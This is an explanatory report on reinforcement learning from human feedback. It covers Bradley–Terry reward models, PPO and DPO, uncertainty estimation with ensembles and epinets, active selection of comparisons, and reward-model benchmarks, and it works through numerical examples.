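# Training Language Models from Human Comparisons: Reward Models and the Choice of What to Label

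## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Usually, people choose the better of two responses to the same request. Developers fit a second model to those choices so that it can score responses nobody has looked at, and then adjust the language model towards responses that score well. RLHF became a standard stage in building chat assistants after 2022, and people's comparisons are now also used to rank finished models. People's time is limited, and a training run needs far more scores than they can give, so researchers have looked for ways to let the system choose which pairs people should judge, an approach known as active query selection. Most of the savings they have measured come from experiments in which a program judged the pairs in place of a person.

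Developers first train a model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. So they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. People write good responses to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 requests at this stage to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

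Training a model to imitate human text has limits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, because both depart from the human text. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct response to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparing two candidates is often much easier than writing an ideal answer.

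### One prompt and two responses

A prompt $x$ is a request to the model, and a response $y$ is the text the model returns. The policy is the language model being trained. In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here it gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$. A labeller is a person who judges responses, and a comparison is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

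Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the second. In PRISM the two responses came from different models, but suppose that a single fine-tuned policy generated both and its developers want to learn from the choice.

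Each comparison records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the labeller's reason for choosing, which may have been accuracy, completeness or caution. People use scales such as marks out of ten inconsistently, which limits how much more a score can reveal than a comparison. In early trials, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that labellers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, while comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the same inconsistency as the reason for asking about pairs.

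### From choices to scores

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, the score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from an existing language model. They replace the last layer, which converts the network's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs the score. The reward model therefore starts with a good deal of knowledge about language, and it only has to learn from the comparisons what people prefer.

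Connecting scores with choices takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a labeller prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores, the reward gap:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller who sees prompt $x$ prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It is written out on the right, where $e$ is about 2.718.

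Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The gap is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements would favour Ramaphosa. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Real labellers depart from the Bradley–Terry assumption in several ways, but it gives developers a definite formula to fit.

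Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise a loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $r_\theta$ is the score the model produces. In each of the $N$ comparisons, indexed by $i$, $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the other one. The expression inside the natural logarithm is the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice.

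The labeller chose Ramaphosa, to which the model had given a probability of 0.73, so this comparison contributes a loss of $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. Had the labeller chosen Zuma, the loss would have been 1.31. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers it, which here widens the gap between the two scores. The strength of the push on that gap equals one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is 0.27 here and would have been 0.73 for Zuma. If the model had already given the labeller's choice a probability of 0.99, the push would be 0.01, and the comparison would change the parameters very little.

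The reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the adjustment also changes scores on other prompts. It may raise the scores of correct answers about other heads of state, but also of long answers or answers with a disclaimer. Only further comparisons in which these features don't occur together can show which of them the reward model should have learned to reward.

Many projects have labellers compare more than two responses at a time, because reading the prompt is a large part of the work. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward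 model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training pairs too closely and predicted new ones worse. They prevented this, and saved computation, by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging the loss over them.

### Updating the policy

Once fitted, the reward model can score the policy's responses without human input. Ouyang and colleagues used another 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The training program draws a prompt, the policy generates a response, and the reward model scores the complete response. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses that scored higher than expected more probable and those that scored lower less probable. A separate network, the value function, predicts the expected score. PPO also limits how far the probabilities can move in each update,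 which keeps training stable.

Left to maximise the score alone, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

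The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ drawn from a collection $D$ and responses $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi$. The reference policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The logarithm is positive when a response is more probable under the current policy than under the reference policy, and negative when it is less probable. Its average over the current policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The whole term is called the KL penalty, and the developers choose its weight, $\beta$.

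A toy case shows the balance. Pretend that the two answers about South Africa are the only possible ones, that the reference policy gives Ramaphosa 40% and Zuma 60%, and that their scores are still 2 and 1. For this objective the best policy has a known form, which Liu and colleagues set out: it multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. With $\beta = 1$, Ramaphosa rises from 40% to 64%. At that point the score minus the penalty is about 1.52 for both answers, so shifting more probability either way gains nothing. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 83%, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it approaches 100%. Doubling every reward gap has exactly the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the size of the gaps matters here as well as the order of the scores. (The same formula is the starting point for direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains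 the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style. InstructGPT's objective also included a term that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF had lowered its performance on some public language benchmarks.

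### Ranking several outputs

A fitted reward model is useful even if the policy never changes. In best-of-n ranking, the policy generates $n$ responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If four answers to the South African question score 2, 1, 0.4 and −0.3, the user sees the first. The method needs no reinforcement learning, and it depends only on the order of the scores, so their units do not matter. However, it requires $n$ generations for every answer. A larger $n$ also creates more opportunities for the reward model's errors to affect the result, since the system can return a bad response if just one receives a mistakenly high score.

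Developers can also train the policy on the responses the reward model scores highest, so that it learns to produce such responses on the first attempt. This family of techniques is called rejection sampling. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) lists it and PPO with a KL penalty as the two popular ways to optimise a policy against a fitted reward model.

### Offline and online collection

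In offline collection, labellers judge responses from a fixed earlier model, typically the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. In online collection, they judge responses from the current policy as it changes, and developers refit the reward model as new comparisons arrive.

Offline collection is much simpler to run, but as training changes the policy, it generates responses unlike any that labellers compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by gathering labels throughout training, more of them early than late, and refitting the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind schedule. Collecting labels during training improved results on summarising but made little difference on simpler style tasks.

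Papers use the terms "offline" and "online" differently. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure offline because they sent labellers large batches and retrained between them. But those batches included summaries from the current policy, so by the definitions above the procedure was online collection in a few large steps. InstructGPT falls between the two, because most of its comparisons came from models fine-tuned only on demonstrations and some came from policies already trained with PPO.

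### Why the number of labels matters

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, each policy produced two million responses during reinforcement learning, and every response needed a score. They collected about 5,000 human labels for the style tasks and 60,000 for summarising, or one for every 400 and every 33 responses respectively. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair of short video clips. At five seconds each, two million judgements would take about 2,800 hours, and reading an article and its summaries takes much longer than watching a clip. People would have to repeat this work for every new training run.

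Almost every score that shapes the policy is extrapolated from a small set of human choices. If the set is too small, or lacks the kinds of response that the policy comes to produce, some scores will be wrong, and a policy trained to get high scores will tend to produce responses that the reward model scores too high. The KL penalty limits the damage, but correcting the scores requires more comparisons or better-chosen ones. A comparison barely changes the reward model if the model can already predict the outcome, so two datasets of the same size and cost can differ greatly in how much they improve it.

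### Origins

The statistical model is much older than language models. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Bradley became interested through taste tests, where judges tire and do better with few samples at a time, as he explains in *Paired Comparisons* (1982). In one example from the 1952 paper, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on different diets. Bradley and Terry wrote the probability that an item is preferred as its worth divided by the sum of both items' worths, which becomes the formula above if the score is the logarithm of the worth. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same model from an axiom about choice in 1959, and some authors add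 his name to it. Two groups independently brought preferences into reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). A year later, one of those groups published *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), whose method selected which behaviour to show the expert next and needed only a couple of dozen rankings on two small test problems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, extended the approach to deep neural networks, still calling it preference-based reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it in 2020 to larger models that summarised Reddit posts. InstructGPT followed in 2022, using all kinds of prompts from OpenAI's customers. Liu and colleagues still present its sequence of demonstrations,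 reward model and PPO as the standard framework in 2026.

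## Types of reward model and where query selection fits

The reward model described above gives each response one score. Developers can also get a reward from a model that reads two responses together, from the policy's own probabilities, from a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge, or from a program that checks the answer. These sources differ in the labels they need and in whether they show where more labels would help, information that most active query selection methods rely on.

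### One score per response

In its simplest form, as Liu and colleagues write it, the single-score model is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the language model's representation of the prompt and response, a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), and $\eta$ is a list of weights of the same length. If $\phi$ stays fixed, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' representations. Developers usually train the whole network, so $\phi$ changes as well.

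Scoring responses separately takes little compute. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 pairs, but the model only has to run sixteen times, because each predicted choice is calculated from the difference between two scores. But each score is only a point estimate, which is a drawback for query selection. A prediction of 50% could mean that people are divided over the pair or that the model was trained on too few labels to predict their choice, and the output doesn't show which.

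### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explains this ambiguity with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. Suppose a network gives each answer a probability of 50%, and two different people then label the drawing. If people are evenly divided, the first label doesn't help predict the second, and each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If everyone sees the same animal but the network hasn't learned which, the two labels will match, and rabbit twice and duck twice each have a probability of 50%. An ordinary network can't distinguish these cases because it predicts one label at a time. In this report's terms, the first case is label noise and the second is model uncertainty, and another label is much more useful in the second.

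An ensemble is the most common way to estimate model uncertainty. Developers fit several reward models to the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to agree where the comparisons provide enough evidence and to differ elsewhere. Suppose three models score response A at 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and response B at 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Their predicted probabilities that a labeller prefers B are 88%, 60% and 29%, which average 59%. For another pair, all three models might predict 59%, giving the same average. A label for A and B would show which models are wrong, while a label for the other pair would be close to a coin toss.

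Running several large networks is expensive, and Osband and colleagues note that practical ensembles often stop at ten members or fewer. Their alternative is the epinet, a small network that developers add to an existing one:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^{L}(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^{P}(\phi(x), z)$$

In this formula $x$ is the whole input, which for a reward model means prompt and response together. The large network's usual output is $\mu(x)$, and $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation. The epistemic index $z$ is a randomly drawn list of numbers. Each value of $z$ produces one version of the prediction, much like one member of an ensemble, and only the small network has to run again for each new value. The prior network $\sigma^{P}$ has fixed random weights, which make the versions differ from the start. Training the learnable part $\sigma^{L}$ on the labels makes the versions converge where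 there is enough data, while they still differ where there is little. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two of those networks. Osband and colleagues call any network with such an index an epistemic neural network, which includes an ensemble if the member's number is treated as the index.

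*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a reward model built on a Google language model with nine billion parameters. It pairs each of 100 small prior networks with a small trainable network and adds their outputs, giving 100 scores for each response. A separate output gives the ordinary point estimate. The extra components increase the parameter count by less than 5%. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) similarly puts an ensemble on top of a frozen language model, using the ensemble's mean as the score and its standard deviation as the uncertainty.

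Sharing one large network keeps the computation manageable in these designs, but it also limits them. If the shared network represents two responses in almost the same way, the small networks on top are all likely to give them similar scores, and the ensemble will appear confident even when that confidence is unwarranted. Asghari and colleagues leave modelling uncertainty deeper inside the reward model to future work.

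A spread of scores can also reflect disagreement among people, which is closer to label noise than to model uncertainty. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train a model that draws 32 scores for each response, aiming to reproduce the range of human opinion. In a dataset where several people rated the same response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the ratings differed by at least two points in 43% of cases. The model's scores fell into separate clusters for 38% of the responses on which people roughly agreed and for 63% of those that drew both low and high ratings. A wide spread may correctly describe a lasting disagreement, in which case further labels would change little.

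### The reward implied by a DPO policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive DPO from the same KL-penalised objective that PPO pursues. The best policy for that objective has the form already used in the toy example about South Africa:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, far too many to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

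$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

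A language model can compute every quantity on the right. The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and to minimise the same kind of loss as for a reward model:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

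The quantity $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. In the toy example with $\beta = 1$, the best policy's implicit rewards are $\log(0.644/0.4)$, about 0.48, for Ramaphosa and $\log(0.356/0.6)$, about −0.52, for Zuma. Both are lower than the original scores of 2 and 1 by $\beta \log Z$, about 1.52, so the gap between them is still 1.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and each response in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. Training on a comparison raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the update is weighted more heavily the more the implicit rewards favour the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit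 reward can represent any reward function compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a shift for each prompt, so the derivation loses no generality beyond that model's own restrictions.

In their experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue, and was simpler to run. But Asghari and colleagues, who update the policy continually as labels arrive, could not get versions without a reward model to compete with their version that had one. The implicit reward also has the same limitation for query selection as an ordinary score, since it is a single number with no indication of how far to trust it.

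### Judging responses in words

A generative reward model produces its judgement as text. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models that read a prompt and two stories and then output A or B. Some learned from examples of correct verdicts and gave the letter immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning, which gave a reward when the final letter was right. Such a model can compare the two responses directly, but its verdict may depend on which comes first, so Raychev and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and dropped pairs whose verdicts cancelled out. The model also outputs a choice, whereas PPO needs a score. They trained their policies with an online form of DPO, which can use choices directly.

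An AI judge works in much the same way but needs no special training. Developers prompt an existing language model to compare or rate responses. *RightDiff* (2026) describes such judges as knowledgeable about the world but prone to stylistic shortcuts when they have no structured procedure to follow. A rubric, or written list of criteria, can supply one. *Skill-RM* (2026) adds reference answers, checklists and tools such as a code checker, and has the judge record evidence for each criterion before reaching a verdict. These resources helped when the judge looked up only what each case required, which raised its average score on three benchmarks from 83.9 to 86.2. Simply appending them to the prompt lowered the average to 81.0.

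An AI judge can give different verdicts when developers run it several times. Wang and colleagues point out that in a generative reward model this variation comes from the random choice of words as the model writes. It may not reflect how much the model has learned about the question, so it isn't necessarily a good estimate of the model's uncertainty.

Some prompts don't need a learned reward model. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or check that a reply avoids the letter "u" as instructed. The reward is then pass or fail, and people's preferences affect it only through the choice of what to check. No such program exists for tone, usefulness or the quality of a story.

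| Type | What goes in | What comes out | Labels needed | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score model | Prompt and one response | One score | Comparisons | No |
| Ensemble or epistemic neural network | Prompt and one response | Several scores | Comparisons | Yes, from the differences between scores |
| Implicit reward in DPO | Probabilities of one response under the policy and the reference policy | One score, up to a shift for each prompt | Comparisons | No |
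| Trained judge of pairs | Prompt and two responses | A or B, sometimes with reasoning | Comparisons | Not by default |
| AI judge | Prompt, one or more responses, often a rubric | A verdict or rating, usually with reasons | None for the task itself | Only variation between repeated verdicts |
| Automatic check | Response, with a known answer, test or rule | Pass or fail | No comparisons, but answers or tests | Not relevant |

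### Decisions in collecting comparisons

Most of these types learn from comparisons, so someone has to choose the prompts, the candidate responses to each prompt, the pair to compare, and the labeller. In active query selection, the system makes at least one of these choices based on what it has learned so far. Melikidze and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the system generates responses to a batch of prompts, predicts each response's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, selects a pair for each prompt, obtains the labels, and refits the reward model before the next batch.

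Methods called "active" often choose only which pair of responses to compare, not which prompts to label. Asghari and colleagues went through their 200,000 training prompts in random order, collecting one comparison for each, and left prompt selection to future work. Melikidze and colleagues also collected one comparison for every prompt in their pool. Both systems therefore collect a label even for a prompt where the reward model's uncertainty is already low for every candidate response.

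The candidate responses limit how much pair selection can achieve. Asghari and colleagues drew sixteen responses from the current policy. Melikidze and colleagues drew one from each of 30 openly available models in 12 families, which gives a much wider range of quality but includes text that the policy being trained might never produce.

Random selection takes any two candidate responses, while the rule that Asghari and colleagues use takes the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble. In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a passage about drinking water is positive or negative in sentiment. The rule ranked "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." lowest, since the two mean the same thing, and "positive" against "Neutral" highest. Other methods need no uncertainty estimate. Melikidze and colleagues tested one that requires no labels, because it pairs a response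 from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumes that the large model's is better. Another requires many labels, because a judge assesses all 30 candidates and the method keeps the best and the worst.

Both teams used models instead of people as labellers. Asghari and colleagues simulated choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model as an AI judge. Neither system chose which labeller to ask, though a developer with both specialists and general staff would have reason to.

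The model that selects the comparisons doesn't have to be the one that developers finally train. Melikidze and colleagues selected pairs with their ensemble, then used the finished datasets both to fit new reward models and to train policies with DPO. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the language model being trained as the reward model that guides selection. Query selection is therefore compatible with several rows of the table, but most selection rules need an uncertainty estimate. A developer with only a single-score model could ask for labels wherever the predicted outcome is near 50%, but this rule would probably give high priority to near-identical answers, such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and to every question on which people will always disagree.

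### Filtering, exploration bonuses and penalties

Developers often filter comparisons that already have labels. Raychev and colleagues, for example, trained on stories from a dataset of Reddit posts whose curators had selected pairs by vote margin, posting time, length and other criteria. Filtering can make a dataset cleaner or training cheaper, but it doesn't save labellers any time because the labels already exist.

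An exploration bonus increases the policy's reward for producing responses that the reward model is uncertain about. This changes the responses the policy generates, so it can add more informative candidates to the pool. Choosing which candidates a labeller sees is a separate step, so a system can use a bonus and select pairs at random, or select pairs actively without a bonus.

Penalising uncertain rewards pushes the policy in the opposite direction. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies several ways of combining an ensemble's scores while the policy trains. In the example above, a policy trained on the mean score would move towards B, which averages 2.5 against A's 2.0, even though one member's score of 4.0 for B may be a mistake. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score instead and favours A, at 1.9 against 1.0. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts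 a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of one, A scores 1.99 and B scores 1.0. A selection rule based on disagreement would instead send A and B to a labeller. The two methods can be used together, with the penalty holding the policy back from B until a label arrives, but a gain from the penalty doesn't show that choosing comparisons well reduces the number of labels needed. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) addresses the large amount of extra memory and computation that ensembles of whole language models use.

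Wang and colleagues apply a similar penalty when ranking finished responses, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean score. The penalty helped in every setting they report, but by less than 0.4 percentage points. Setting aside the 30% of cases with the most uncertain outcomes helped much more. On one benchmark, accuracy at picking the more helpful of two responses rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on the remaining cases.

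### Testing reward models

The usual way to test a reward model is to count how often it agrees with a known ranking of responses. *RewardBench* (2024) did this using prompts paired with a better and a worse response, and tested both ordinary reward models and the implicit rewards of DPO policies. As models improved, its scores became a poor guide to performance after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

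*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, and staying on topic), the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing earns 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right answers. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

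The best scores are now in the mid-eighties, and no type is clearly ahead. In *Skill-RM*'s June 2026 comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score model with eight billion parameters, scores 84.1. The 27-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5 scores 81.1 as a plain AI judge and 85.0 with *Skill-RM*'s criteria and tools. Behind these averages, scores vary widely between domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that its rubric-based judge beats Skywork on precise instruction following, 81.9 to 64.1, but loses on safety, 72.4 to 96.7. Skywork's developers had trained it on preference data made specially for safety.

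How well such scores predict output quality depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of sixteen responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. But when they used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Within that range, extra labels that made the reward model more accurate might not have improved the policy. Some high-scoring reward models produced worse policies than those did. The policy often improved very little when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or was trained on a different mix of prompts.

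We might expect this because the benchmark, like best-of-n ranking, mostly tests the order of fixed responses, whereas PPO also depends on the size of the gaps and moves the policy towards responses that the benchmark doesn't contain. In a small comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with each of three reward models, and the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score (66.5, against 65.6 and 62.9) produced the weakest policy. The average over all their benchmarks ranked the three in the same order as the policies they produced, but with only three models that could easily be luck.

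Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal among generative reward models. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested, but judges that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Within a single training run, a judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version at 82.3%. These results depend on the assessor, a larger answer-at-once model trained on Reddit votes that had also supplied the labels for the smaller judges. When a different language model compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the policies trained by answer-at-once judges in only 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the advantage.

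## What comparisons can determine in theory

Even if developers could collect unlimited comparisons and fit the reward model perfectly, some properties of its scores would still be arbitrary. And if people disagree in certain ways, no set of scores can match their choices.

### Gaps and levels

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so developers could add 10 to both scores for one prompt and subtract 4 from both for the next without changing any prediction about two responses to the same prompt. More generally, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + c(x)$ fit the comparisons equally well for any function $c$. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value, and here only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts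 and colleagues, 2022) formally analyzes such cases, in which several reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data.

The arbitrary levels don't affect best-of-n ranking or training with a KL penalty, because both compare responses to the same prompt. They matter when scores are compared across prompts. If a proof scores 8 and a poem scores 3, the comparisons give no reason to think the proof is better. A developer who kept only responses scoring above 5 might throw away good poems and keep poor proofs. Ouyang and colleagues' choice of zero point doesn't help, because it sets one constant for the whole dataset rather than one for each prompt.

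Even the size of a gap depends on an assumption about how consistently people choose. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the gap by a number for the labeller's reliability. A gap of 1 judged with reliability 0.5 gives the same 62% to 38% split as a gap of 0.5 judged with reliability 1. Only the product can be estimated from the choices, so careless labelling shrinks the fitted gaps, and the policy moves less under the same KL penalty.

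Labellers could determine the levels by comparing responses to different prompts, for example by judging whether a proof answers its prompt better than a poem answers its own. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that the theory allows such comparisons. They also expect them to produce more accurate labels, because two responses from one policy to the same prompt are often about equally good and therefore easy to rank wrongly. In their example with normally distributed rewards, labellers get 67% of pairs right, and 84% if the variance of the rewards is ten times larger. Pairs drawn across prompts differ more on average, and for a broad class of distributions they prove that labels on these pairs are at least as accurate as labels on same-prompt pairs.

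Their experiments supported this. With 40,000 labels, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was large when the same-prompt responses were close in quality and small when each pair held the best and worst of ten. However, the labellers were simulated using existing reward models. These score every response, so they can compare a proof with a poem as easily as two poems, even if the levels of their scores are arbitrary, while people might find a comparison between a proof and a poem hard to make sense of.

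### How error depends on labels and features

With the linear reward $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, the gap between two responses is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \eta^\top \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$$

and the Bradley–Terry model becomes $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\eta^\top \Delta)$. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Each comparison is one observation. The outcome is whether the labeller chose the first response, and the inputs are the feature differences $\Delta$. Ordinary logistic regression also has a constant term, but as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out, a constant added to every reward cancels here. So does any feature that depends only on the prompt.

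Suppose there are two features, correctness and caution, each either 0 or 1. The Ramaphosa answer has both and the Zuma answer has neither, so $\Delta = (1,1)$. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a gap of 1, and so do weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If every labelled pair had this same $\Delta$, the labels would determine the sum of the two weights but not the individual weights. Labelling a single pair of answers that differ only in caution would begin to distinguish the two weights.

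Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error for $N$ comparisons and $d$ features. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(\hat\eta - \eta^*)^\top \Delta_i\big]^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\hat\eta$ are the fitted weights, $\eta^*$ the true ones, and $C$ a constant that depends on how large the rewards can be. The left-hand side is the typical error in the reward gaps of the labelled pairs. Four times as many labels halve the bound. Moving from the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B to the 8,192 of LLaMA 70B takes about twice as many labels to keep it where it was.

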